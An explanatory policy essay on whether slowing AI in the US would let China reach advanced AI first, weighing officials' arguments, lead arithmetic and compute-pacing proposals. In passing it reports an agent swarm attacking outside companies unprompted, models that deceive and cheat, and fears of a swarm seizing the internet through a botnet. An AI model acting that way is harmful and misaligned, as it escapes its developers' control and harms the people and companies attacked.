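# Does regulating AI in one country change which country reaches advanced AI first?

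## The question and how to reason about it

When a government considers slowing AI development, the usual objection is that a rival country will carry on and overtake it. Testing that objection requires a conditional forecast of whether another country would reach advanced AI first if rules slowed AI in one country. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. The main case is the United States, which leads, and China, which follows, but the reasoning applies to any leader and follower.

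### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, told his industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which models gain capability, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. His second was that in July a swarm of agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had attacked outside companies without being told to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe. This danger is generally called loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. By that evening the heads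 of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

Officials in Washington disagreed. On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the same argument on 8 September, before the essay came out, in response to similar earlier appeals: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

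The biggest of those earlier appeals was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement dated 28 July and signed by more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. A national law can solve this problem among one country's companies because it binds all of them at the same time. It does not solve the same problem between countries, which is the one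 Bessent and Johnson had in mind.

Amodei used to share their view. In January 2026 he still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would press on while democracies held back, as Puel (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Even after the September essay, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would come if China chose not to slow. Qi (2026) cited that remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Beijing gave him little encouragement in public: a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the slowdown talk by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

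The two governments have talked since. In mid-September Bessent said the US was open to discussing "shared risks", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and later that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By November Bessent was describing a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", with exchanges on how to test models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to the ChinaTechNews.com article *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

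### Who is racing, and to what

Only a few companies could plausibly reach advanced AI first. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and building one takes a vast amount of compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. The US companies that can afford this are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Those in China include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi judged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both from the summer of 2026, "landed close to the US capability frontier", though they thought the US was still ahead. Both models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them.

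The American and Chinese efforts affect each other. Export controls by the US and its allies on advanced chips and chipmaking tools limit the compute that Chinese companies can get. Chinese companies also learn from American models, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms were distilling closed American models, according to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

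Advanced AI has more than one definition, and a country could be first by one and second by another. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, its leaders and Nvidia's Huang spoke openly of the arrival of AGI, Axios reported. If they were right, the US has already come first by that definition, and no future rule can change that. "Super intelligence", the term Bessent prefers, usually means something well beyond human experts.

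### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who opposes an AI rule by saying "We will lose our edge to China" is making three claims. The first is that American models are ahead now. The second is a forecast that the US would reach advanced AI first without the rule. The third is that the rule would change which country gets there first.

Evidence for the first is weak evidence for the other two. China might be closing the gap for reasons unrelated to American law, such as cheaper electricity or better homegrown chips. If it is closing the gap fast enough, it will reach advanced AI first with or without the rule, and regulation would not be the cause. Or the American lead might be long enough that a rule shortens it without changing the order. Johnson's phrase could mean a smaller edge or no edge at all, and most of the argument is about which of these would happen. A rule could even help the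 leader. If a law forced American companies to guard their models better against theft, it might slow them somewhat but slow their imitators more.

We can observe only one outcome, either with the rule or without it, so it is most useful to state the rule's effect as the difference between the chance that the US is first if the rule passes and the chance that it is first if the rule does not pass.

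### What sort of rule

Regulations differ widely in how much they burden developers. The lightest require only disclosure, so developers publish their safety plans or report serious incidents and otherwise carry on. Mandatory testing or licensing is heavier, because a model has to pass an evaluation, or its developer has to get permission, before a step such as release. Amodei asked for something of this kind in June. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about how slowly legislation moves. Pacing is heavier still. It deliberately limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development, as would the "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The heaviest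 is a pause, which halts the training of more capable models for a set time or until certain conditions are met.

Much of the September exchange was at cross purposes because of this. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Johnson was arguing against an "emergency moratorium" (quoted in Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*), which is a pause, and Amodei had not proposed one. Johnson also told reporters that AI needs independent auditors and transparency from developers, both of which belong with the two lighter kinds of rule.

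They disagreed mainly about whether government should limit the pace. "If they want to slow it down, they should," Johnson said of the companies, and Bessent said that they could "stop any time", according to KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). The official position is a little odd, because if slowing down gives China the lead, it does so whether Congress or a company's board orders it. But the position could be consistent. A company can drop a voluntary limit the day a Chinese rival gets close, while Congress might need a year to repeal a statute. Officials may also expect that companies will never voluntarily slow down much. Bessent also had an objection that has little to do with China. He did not want government to become a "liability shield" for the labs, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

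The effect of a rule also depends on whether it restricts development, meaning what a company may train or how, or release, meaning who may use the finished model. In the summer of 2026 the US government imposed several restrictions on release with little warning. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported. Such restrictions reduce a company's sales and feedback from users, but they need not stop it from training the next model or from using the withheld one in its own research. By contrast, OpenAI voluntarily paused parts of its frontier-model development in response to the July attack, and a pause of that kind directly delays a company's progress toward advanced AI. A restriction on release might even slow the follower more than the leader, since the follower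 can't distill a model it can't query.

A rule's effect also depends on which companies it covers. An American law on training applies to companies that train in America, but not to the Chinese developer Moonshot. A rule on market access applies to every company that wants to sell in the country, including foreign ones. The European Union's AI Act works this way for general-purpose models. Such a rule spreads the burden more evenly between rivals, but only partly, because a Chinese developer can give up American customers and serve its home market, or publish its model's weights, which makes a ban on sales hard to enforce.

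### The arithmetic of a lead

Some simple bookkeeping helps to keep all this straight. It comes from no published model, and it needs four quantities.

- L is the lead, the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The lead that matters is the one at advanced AI with no rule in place. Today's lead is only a guide to that.
- d is the delay, the number of months by which the rule postpones the leader's arrival, compared with no rule.
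- s is the pass-through, the share of the leader's delay that also delays the follower, because the follower builds on the leader's work. It normally runs from 0 to 1.
- r is the reaction, the number of months by which the follower speeds up by choice because the leader slowed. If the follower chooses to slow down too, r is negative.

With the rule, the leader arrives d months later than it would have. The follower arrives s × d months later, because it has less to copy, and r months earlier, because it tries harder. What remains of the lead is L − (1 − s) × d − r, so the leader stays first as long as

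(1 − s) × d + r < L

If the leader is 7 months ahead and a testing requirement delays it by 3 months without affecting the follower, then L = 7, d = 3, s = 0 and r = 0. The left side is 3, so the lead shrinks to 4 months. A year-long pause with the same lead might pass half its delay through to the follower, which also speeds up by 2 months. Then L = 7, d = 12, s = 0.5 and r = 2. The left side is 6 + 2 = 8, so the follower arrives a month ahead. If the follower instead slows down by 2 months, then r = −2, the left side falls to 4, and the leader keeps a 3-month lead after the same pause.

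Rearranging the inequality shows that the leader stays first if its delay is shorter than (L − r) / (1 − s). With a 7-month lead, no pass-through and no reaction, the limit is 7 months. With the second example's pass-through and reaction, it is 10 months. Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. If only the US delayed by that long, with a 7-month lead and no reaction from China, it would stay first only if pass-through were above roughly 0.42 for a one-year delay, or 0.71 for a two-year delay.

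People who think regulation would give away the US lead tend to assume that the lead is small, that regulation would cause a long delay, and that the rival would speed up. People who think the US can slow down without losing its lead assume that the lead is longer or that much of the delay would pass through to the rival. A third group accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it matters, because they see little to gain from being first to build something that nobody can control.

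Nobody knows the four numbers in this arithmetic, and using averages for them can mislead. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be 4 months or 10, and a rule delays the leader by 6 months without affecting the follower. The leader would always win without the rule, but with it the leader loses half the time, even though the average lead of 7 months is longer than the delay.

The terms also affect one another. A long, public pause gives a rival a reason to speed up and time to do it, so r probably grows with d. Pass-through depends on the kind of rule as well as its length. Because s is a share of the leader's delay, the formula can't account for a release restriction that doesn't delay the leader but still deprives the follower of outputs to copy. Export controls, if they work, change L, so a government that tightens them while slowing its own companies changes two terms at once.

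Months may also be the wrong unit for measuring a lead. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, a 7-month lead makes the leader a little over twice as capable as the follower. If recursive self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, a 4-month lead makes it four times as capable. A country's lead could therefore shrink from 7 months to 4 while its advantage in capability grew, though each further month it spent waiting on a rule would also set it back more.

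## The case that regulation gives the lead away

The officials who warn that regulation would hand the lead to China usually do it in a sentence or two, at a press conference or on social media. Put together, their remarks make a fairly complete argument with five premises:

1. The American lead is short.
2. Rules delay developers more than their wording suggests.
3. China will not slow down because the US does.
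4. Coming second would be extremely costly.
5. Rules, once made, tend to grow.

If all five are true, even a modest testing law is dangerous, because it starts a delay that could lose the US its lead and that the US may not be able to end.

### What its supporters say

Vice President JD Vance told the broadcaster Glenn Beck, in remarks published by TheBlaze, that the US was "probably 12 months, maybe two years ahead" in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. This did not reassure him, since in AI "12 months is a generation", and he feared that if China caught up the US might never regain an edge. His estimate covers what goes into AI models, not how good the models are. President Trump sounded more relaxed in December 2025, when he said, "Right now, we're winning by a lot," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

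The fullest complaint about the rules themselves comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI until the spring of 2026. That August he dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices known for long waits. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". His point about queues is a good one, because an agency that needs three weeks to test a model and receives two models a month falls further behind every month, and models soon wait longer than the test itself takes. But if models queue only for release, the wait need not hold up research.

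Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the US on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content, and that the US won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. The Chinese rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its AI companies. But Sacks had in mind constraints that slow the training of better models, and labelling requirements probably do little to slow it.

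Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules so stringent that only Anthropic could easily comply with them. This accusation fits poorly with Sacks's warning about China, because rules that a leading company can easily comply with don't delay it much, and leading companies are the ones that would reach advanced AI first. Sacks could answer that the country moves faster with more competitors. Amodei's defence was that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones. That answers the charge of capture, but slowing frontier companies would worry anyone who cares mainly about the American lead.

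Bessent's "the Chinese won't pause" is the bluntest statement about China's intentions. Vance was more tentative in May 2025, when the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and then Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (later quoted by Lawfare). By September 2026 he was asking for rules that Congress and the White House could agree on, and that would address the risks while keeping the US ahead (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026). He still distrusted the companies' requests for regulation, which he called a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026).

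The strongest language concerns the consequences of losing. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told a hearing in June that the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy and "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the same reasoning to the armed forces, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Lawfare also reported. Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

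Trump made this case several times that September. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that on the 13th, in Ireland, he granted that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. In the same post, quoted in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart'* (Chitwood, 2026), he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) quotes him writing on the 21st, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and later telling the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Trump therefore accepted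 that the government can restrain AI companies, but he wanted to decide case by case.

The idea that rules grow draws more on a general distrust of regulators than on anything about AI. The argument is that an agency that starts with a short safety test acquires staff, a budget and a reason to test for more things, and that after any accident politicians find it easier to add a requirement than to remove one. But the best-known American AI law was scaled back. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado was under unusual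 pressure, though, because both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original law.

Some of the people who once gave this warning have since changed their position. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that one peril of regulation was slowing American industry so that China or someone else made faster progress. But at the same hearing he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. In September 2026, he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown despite his worry about China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

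### The campaign against state laws

In US policy debates, people have mostly used this argument against state laws. Congress has not passed a general law on AI development, so states such as California and Colorado have written their own rules. Opponents want federal law to override these rules, which lawyers call preemption.

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter, voted with the majority. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were looking for another way to override state AI laws that November. When that effort also stalled, Trump acted without Congress.

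Trump justified Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the grounds that the US is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it. ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025) reported that he complained at the signing that companies could not invest if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", while Chinese companies could go to their central government alone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that Sacks championed the order after months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

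A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order works indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The only state law that Trump criticised by name was Colorado's. He objected that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. A law that makes developers test frontier models before training larger ones might decide which country reaches advanced AI first, but a rule about discrimination in lending or hiring is unlikely to. The order treats both kinds of law as obstacles to winning.

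The administration followed the order with a four-page legislative framework on 20 March 2026, written by Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios (DHInsights, *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026). The framework was not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC responded that the commission has no power to do this, Broadband Breakfast reported.

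Congress has been moving toward a narrower approach. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, and protect minors. But on 19 November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. That would defeat much of the purpose of preemption for people who want fewer rules to help their country in the AI race. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect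 the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though they think a federal standard is now possible.

The White House has relied on promises from the leading AI companies. On 29 September they signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which commits them to internal controls and to internal and external review. Speaker Johnson stressed that the commitments are voluntary, and described the task as balancing safety and public benefit with "the necessity of maintaining our edge over China" (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). When Trump agreed to the incident hotline with Xi Jinping that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

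### How much of the chain has to hold

Against a light rule, such as a short test before release, the argument needs all five premises. If the American lead is 12 months, Vance's lower figure, a test that delays American companies by three months would still leave them nine months ahead, assuming China's pace didn't change. For China to get ahead, the test would have to cause more than four times the intended delay or grow into a much heavier rule. Against a one-year pause, the argument needs only that the lead is shorter than a year, that China carries on, and that being second is very bad, because the delay is part of the proposal.

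An argument that depends on several premises is weaker than it sounds when each premise is likely but not certain. If each of the five premises here has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The argument against a pause requires only three of them, and the chance that all three are true is about 51%. The premises are not fully independent, since a short lead might itself encourage China to press on, but the argument is still much stronger against a pause than against a disclosure law.

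The claim that "China won't pause" also leaves out pass-through, the delay that Chinese developers would suffer whether they chose it or not. It covers only what Beijing would choose.

The argument can also be made with fewer premises. If losing would be as bad as Bessent says, a rule could be a mistake even if it probably wouldn't change who is first, because a rise of two percentage points in the chance of a Chinese win would be a serious harm. This version requires only some chance that the lead is short. But the same reasoning applies to loss of control. If that would also be a catastrophe, a rule that cuts its probability by two points is very valuable, and the case against the rule depends on which catastrophe is worse. Hegseth at least made such a comparison, for military AI. Bessent moved some way toward one in October, when he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development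 and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

Another version of the argument is about keeping a large lead, so it applies even if Trump was right that the US is winning by a lot. If every month of lead brings military or economic benefits, any delay that doesn't slow China equally would lose the US some of those benefits. That is a reason to weigh the delay against a rule's benefits, but it isn't evidence that China would get to advanced AI first because of the rule.

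Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that there are two races, one to superintelligence and one to supply the open-weight models that everybody else builds on. China already leads the second, he writes, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. He thinks Amodei's plan would make things worse because it would require owners to be able to withdraw their models, which is impossible with open-weight models once people have downloaded them. This is a serious objection to that requirement, but it concerns who gains users and influence. A country could lead in downloads without being the first to build advanced AI.

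### Selling chips to the rival

Anyone who finds a few months' delay at home intolerable because of China should be just as worried about speeding China up. Critics say the Trump administration is inconsistent on this point. On 8 December 2025, three days before he signed the order against state laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was less powerful than Nvidia's best chip but much more powerful than the one it had designed to comply with the export controls. If those sales give Chinese developers substantially more compute, they shorten the US lead just as a delay at home would.

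In May 2025, Sacks had already cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

The administration replies that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to the American system. Engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, also loses a sale for every chip Nvidia sells in China, which leaves it with less money and experience to improve its own chips. On this view, the sales help China now but hold back its chip industry later, and Washington can still cut off supply in a crisis.

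A person can consistently hold both positions, but only by assuming that advanced AI is still some years away. The extra compute helps Chinese developers as soon as they install the chips, whereas weakening Huawei might take years to make a difference. If advanced AI is only a year or two away, as much of the talk about superintelligence implies, that benefit may come too late. The sales also can't weaken Huawei unless China wants the chips, and within days of Trump's announcement Sacks himself said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

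The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to everyone who talks about the race. Banks sponsored a bill in 2025 that would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Amodei also opposes chip sales to China, and wants to use the time gained by blocking them to slow AI development at home.

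## The case that the leader can afford to slow down

A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to test its models, guard its laboratories and work out how to control what it has built, and still reach advanced AI first. On this view, a lead is valuable mainly because it gives the leader time to be careful.

People who hold this view disagree about how much the US can slow down. The blogger Scott Alexander defends rules that would barely delay it, so he could be entirely right without his argument supporting a delay of a year. Avi Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the US's much larger stock of chips gives it room for a real slowdown. Amodei would like an extra year or two.

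### Rules too small to matter

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander separated the race into compute, models and applications. He wrote that the US had a large lead in compute, worth one or two years, and that it also led in models because a model's quality depends mainly on how much compute goes into training it. He thought China's best hope was applications such as factory robots and drones. He described China's strategy as staying a year or two behind on models, putting them to use faster than Americans do, and building up its own chip industry over about a decade.

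The safety rules under debate in 2025 applied to models, where the US was strong. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill called for the biggest companies to publish safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report to the government if they could. Alexander estimated that complying would cost about 1% as much as training a model. He worried more about laws like Colorado's original AI Act, which required yearly impact assessments from the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI. Such laws slow adoption, where he expects China to compete hardest.

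He also thought safety rules might help the US on balance, for four reasons:

- Rules that make companies account for how they protect their models' weights keep out Chinese spies as well as keeping dangerous AI in.
- Safety advocates want chips that report their location, so that governments can monitor a future treaty. The same chips would expose smuggling to China.
- If the US takes safety seriously, Chinese officials who want to do the same may find it easier to argue for it at home.
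- Small rules now could prevent a catastrophe that would lead to much bigger rules later. He compared this to what happened to aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The events of 2026 support half of that last point. Although the attack by OpenAI's agents in July hurt nobody, within months people were proposing much heavier rules than any Alexander had discussed. But SB 53 was already law when the attack happened, and did not prevent it. The point about security is stronger, though requiring companies to describe their security is weaker than requiring them to improve it.

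Alexander said the threat from China would become a relevant reply to safety advocates if they began asking for rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps around the time China solved its chip shortage, which he expected in the 2030s. Such proposals appeared within a year. His argument still supports disclosure and testing rules, but slowing AI development requires a different argument.

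### Paying with chips

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether American security would suffer if the US ran frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they kept deploying AI. He assumes that this "pacing" would make AI safer. He concludes that the US can pace without undermining its security because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead of several years, and its few months' lead in research matters less. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argued that a large total supply of compute lets American companies try more approaches and deploy AI more widely even when Chinese models are nearly as good.

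A company that caps its research on making models more capable keeps its chips and can use them for other work. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a cap reduces the share of a company's compute used for this research from 64% to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safety research also gets more. If China came too close, the company could move chips back to capability research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast, given equally good models. It could therefore match China's pace with only part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers.

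He adds that pacing might cause no delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided them. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, puts the same idea as a slogan, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." This is plausible for a single company but less convincing for a country with five leading companies, because the country's arrival date depends on whichever company gets there first, and Anthropic or Google can carry on while OpenAI recovers.

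Parrack's point about theft is stronger. A research lead is worth little if China can steal a model's weights and catch up overnight, and he thinks the leading labs are not on track to be able to keep out a determined government. Slowing research would give the labs time to improve their security but would not make them do it, so a law that slowed research would also need to set security standards.

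Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute in a single national project while American companies go on competing with one another. The leading American company has only 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, so four Chinese companies of that size would together have slightly more than it does. On Parrack's figures the American total is still large enough to cope. If China put half its compute into research, he calculates, an American lab could match that and leave the US with about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. (Call China's total 1 unit and the American total 9. Matching half a unit leaves 8.5 units against 0.5.)

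This works only if the matching effort happens inside one company or a joint project. Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute. Applied to all 9 units, that leaves 1.35 units for research, well above China's half unit. But if five companies share it equally, each has 0.27, about half of what the pooled Chinese project has. A cap could therefore leave every American company behind the Chinese project, even though the US as a whole would use more compute for research. To avoid this, the US could let its companies pool some research too, or base the cap on the size of the largest Chinese project. The second option is close to Parrack's suggestion of spending perhaps twice what China does.

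Another objection is that export controls might fail, and the US would then lose its compute advantage. US policy makes this a serious worry. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between dealmaking with Beijing and strict enforcement of the controls, and think a middle path is more likely than either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Chinese chipmaking still to be behind in 2027 and 2028, but thinks China could make a significant number of chips if the US keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly. Failed controls would hurt the US at any speed, so this is to some extent an argument for enforcing them rather than against slowing down. But slowing down would make the US depend more on the controls, because it would have only its compute lead left if it gave up its research lead, and the controls would have to hold for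 longer.

The last objection is that the US might misjudge the gap and fall behind. On Parrack's figures, an American company 3 months behind but working 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over 3 months. However, the 1.9 applies only if both companies have equally good models to help with the research, and a company that has fallen behind has worse ones. If AI is doing most of the research by then, a 3-month deficit might grow. The US would also have to notice that it was behind, which would be hard if the best Chinese model were still secret.

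### The missile gap

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect pacing to let China win the AI race are misreading "Beijing's capabilities". The missile gap in his title was the belief, widespread in the US in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few such missiles and that the US was ahead, but the US still went on to build a much larger missile force.

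The comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence before dropping a safety measure out of fear of China, but it isn't evidence about China itself. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In the late 1940s the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in 1953, but they tested one in August 1949. The AI gap is easier to observe in one respect, because anyone can download and test the leading Chinese models. Outsiders can't easily see how much compute China has or what its companies have not released, though, and a forecast of who will be first depends heavily on both.

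### Amodei's three steps

Amodei also thinks the US can slow down and stay ahead, but his plan relies more on agreements. It has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order.

The first step is to put outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with roughly an employee's access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights that line. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

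Evaluators need not slow a company down much. Their purpose is to give rivals and governments reason to believe a company that says it has slowed down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In November Amodei proposed requiring evaluators by law, which partly answers the objection.

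In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had earlier proposed a similar scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when a model fails. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be guilty of collusion. The companies have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call "a ruse". Even a perfect agreement would bind only companies in democratic countries, and China could use the time to catch up.

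The third step is therefore for the US and other democracies to seek coordination with China, with ways to verify compliance. Amodei wants the US to keep its export controls while it negotiates. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the US should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The controls protect the American lead if the talks fail, but they may also make failure more likely if Beijing sees a slowdown combined with chip controls as a way to keep China behind the US.

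Amodei would use the time gained by slowing down for alignment research and public debate about how to use AI. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weaker models of that time, and he likens studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. In September, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as the one in July could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

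If he is right about 2023, the timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. People learn little from slowing down for a month before models can do anything dangerous, which is a reason to keep the lead and slow down later. But if a country waits, its rival may catch up in the meantime by copying or stealing its technology.

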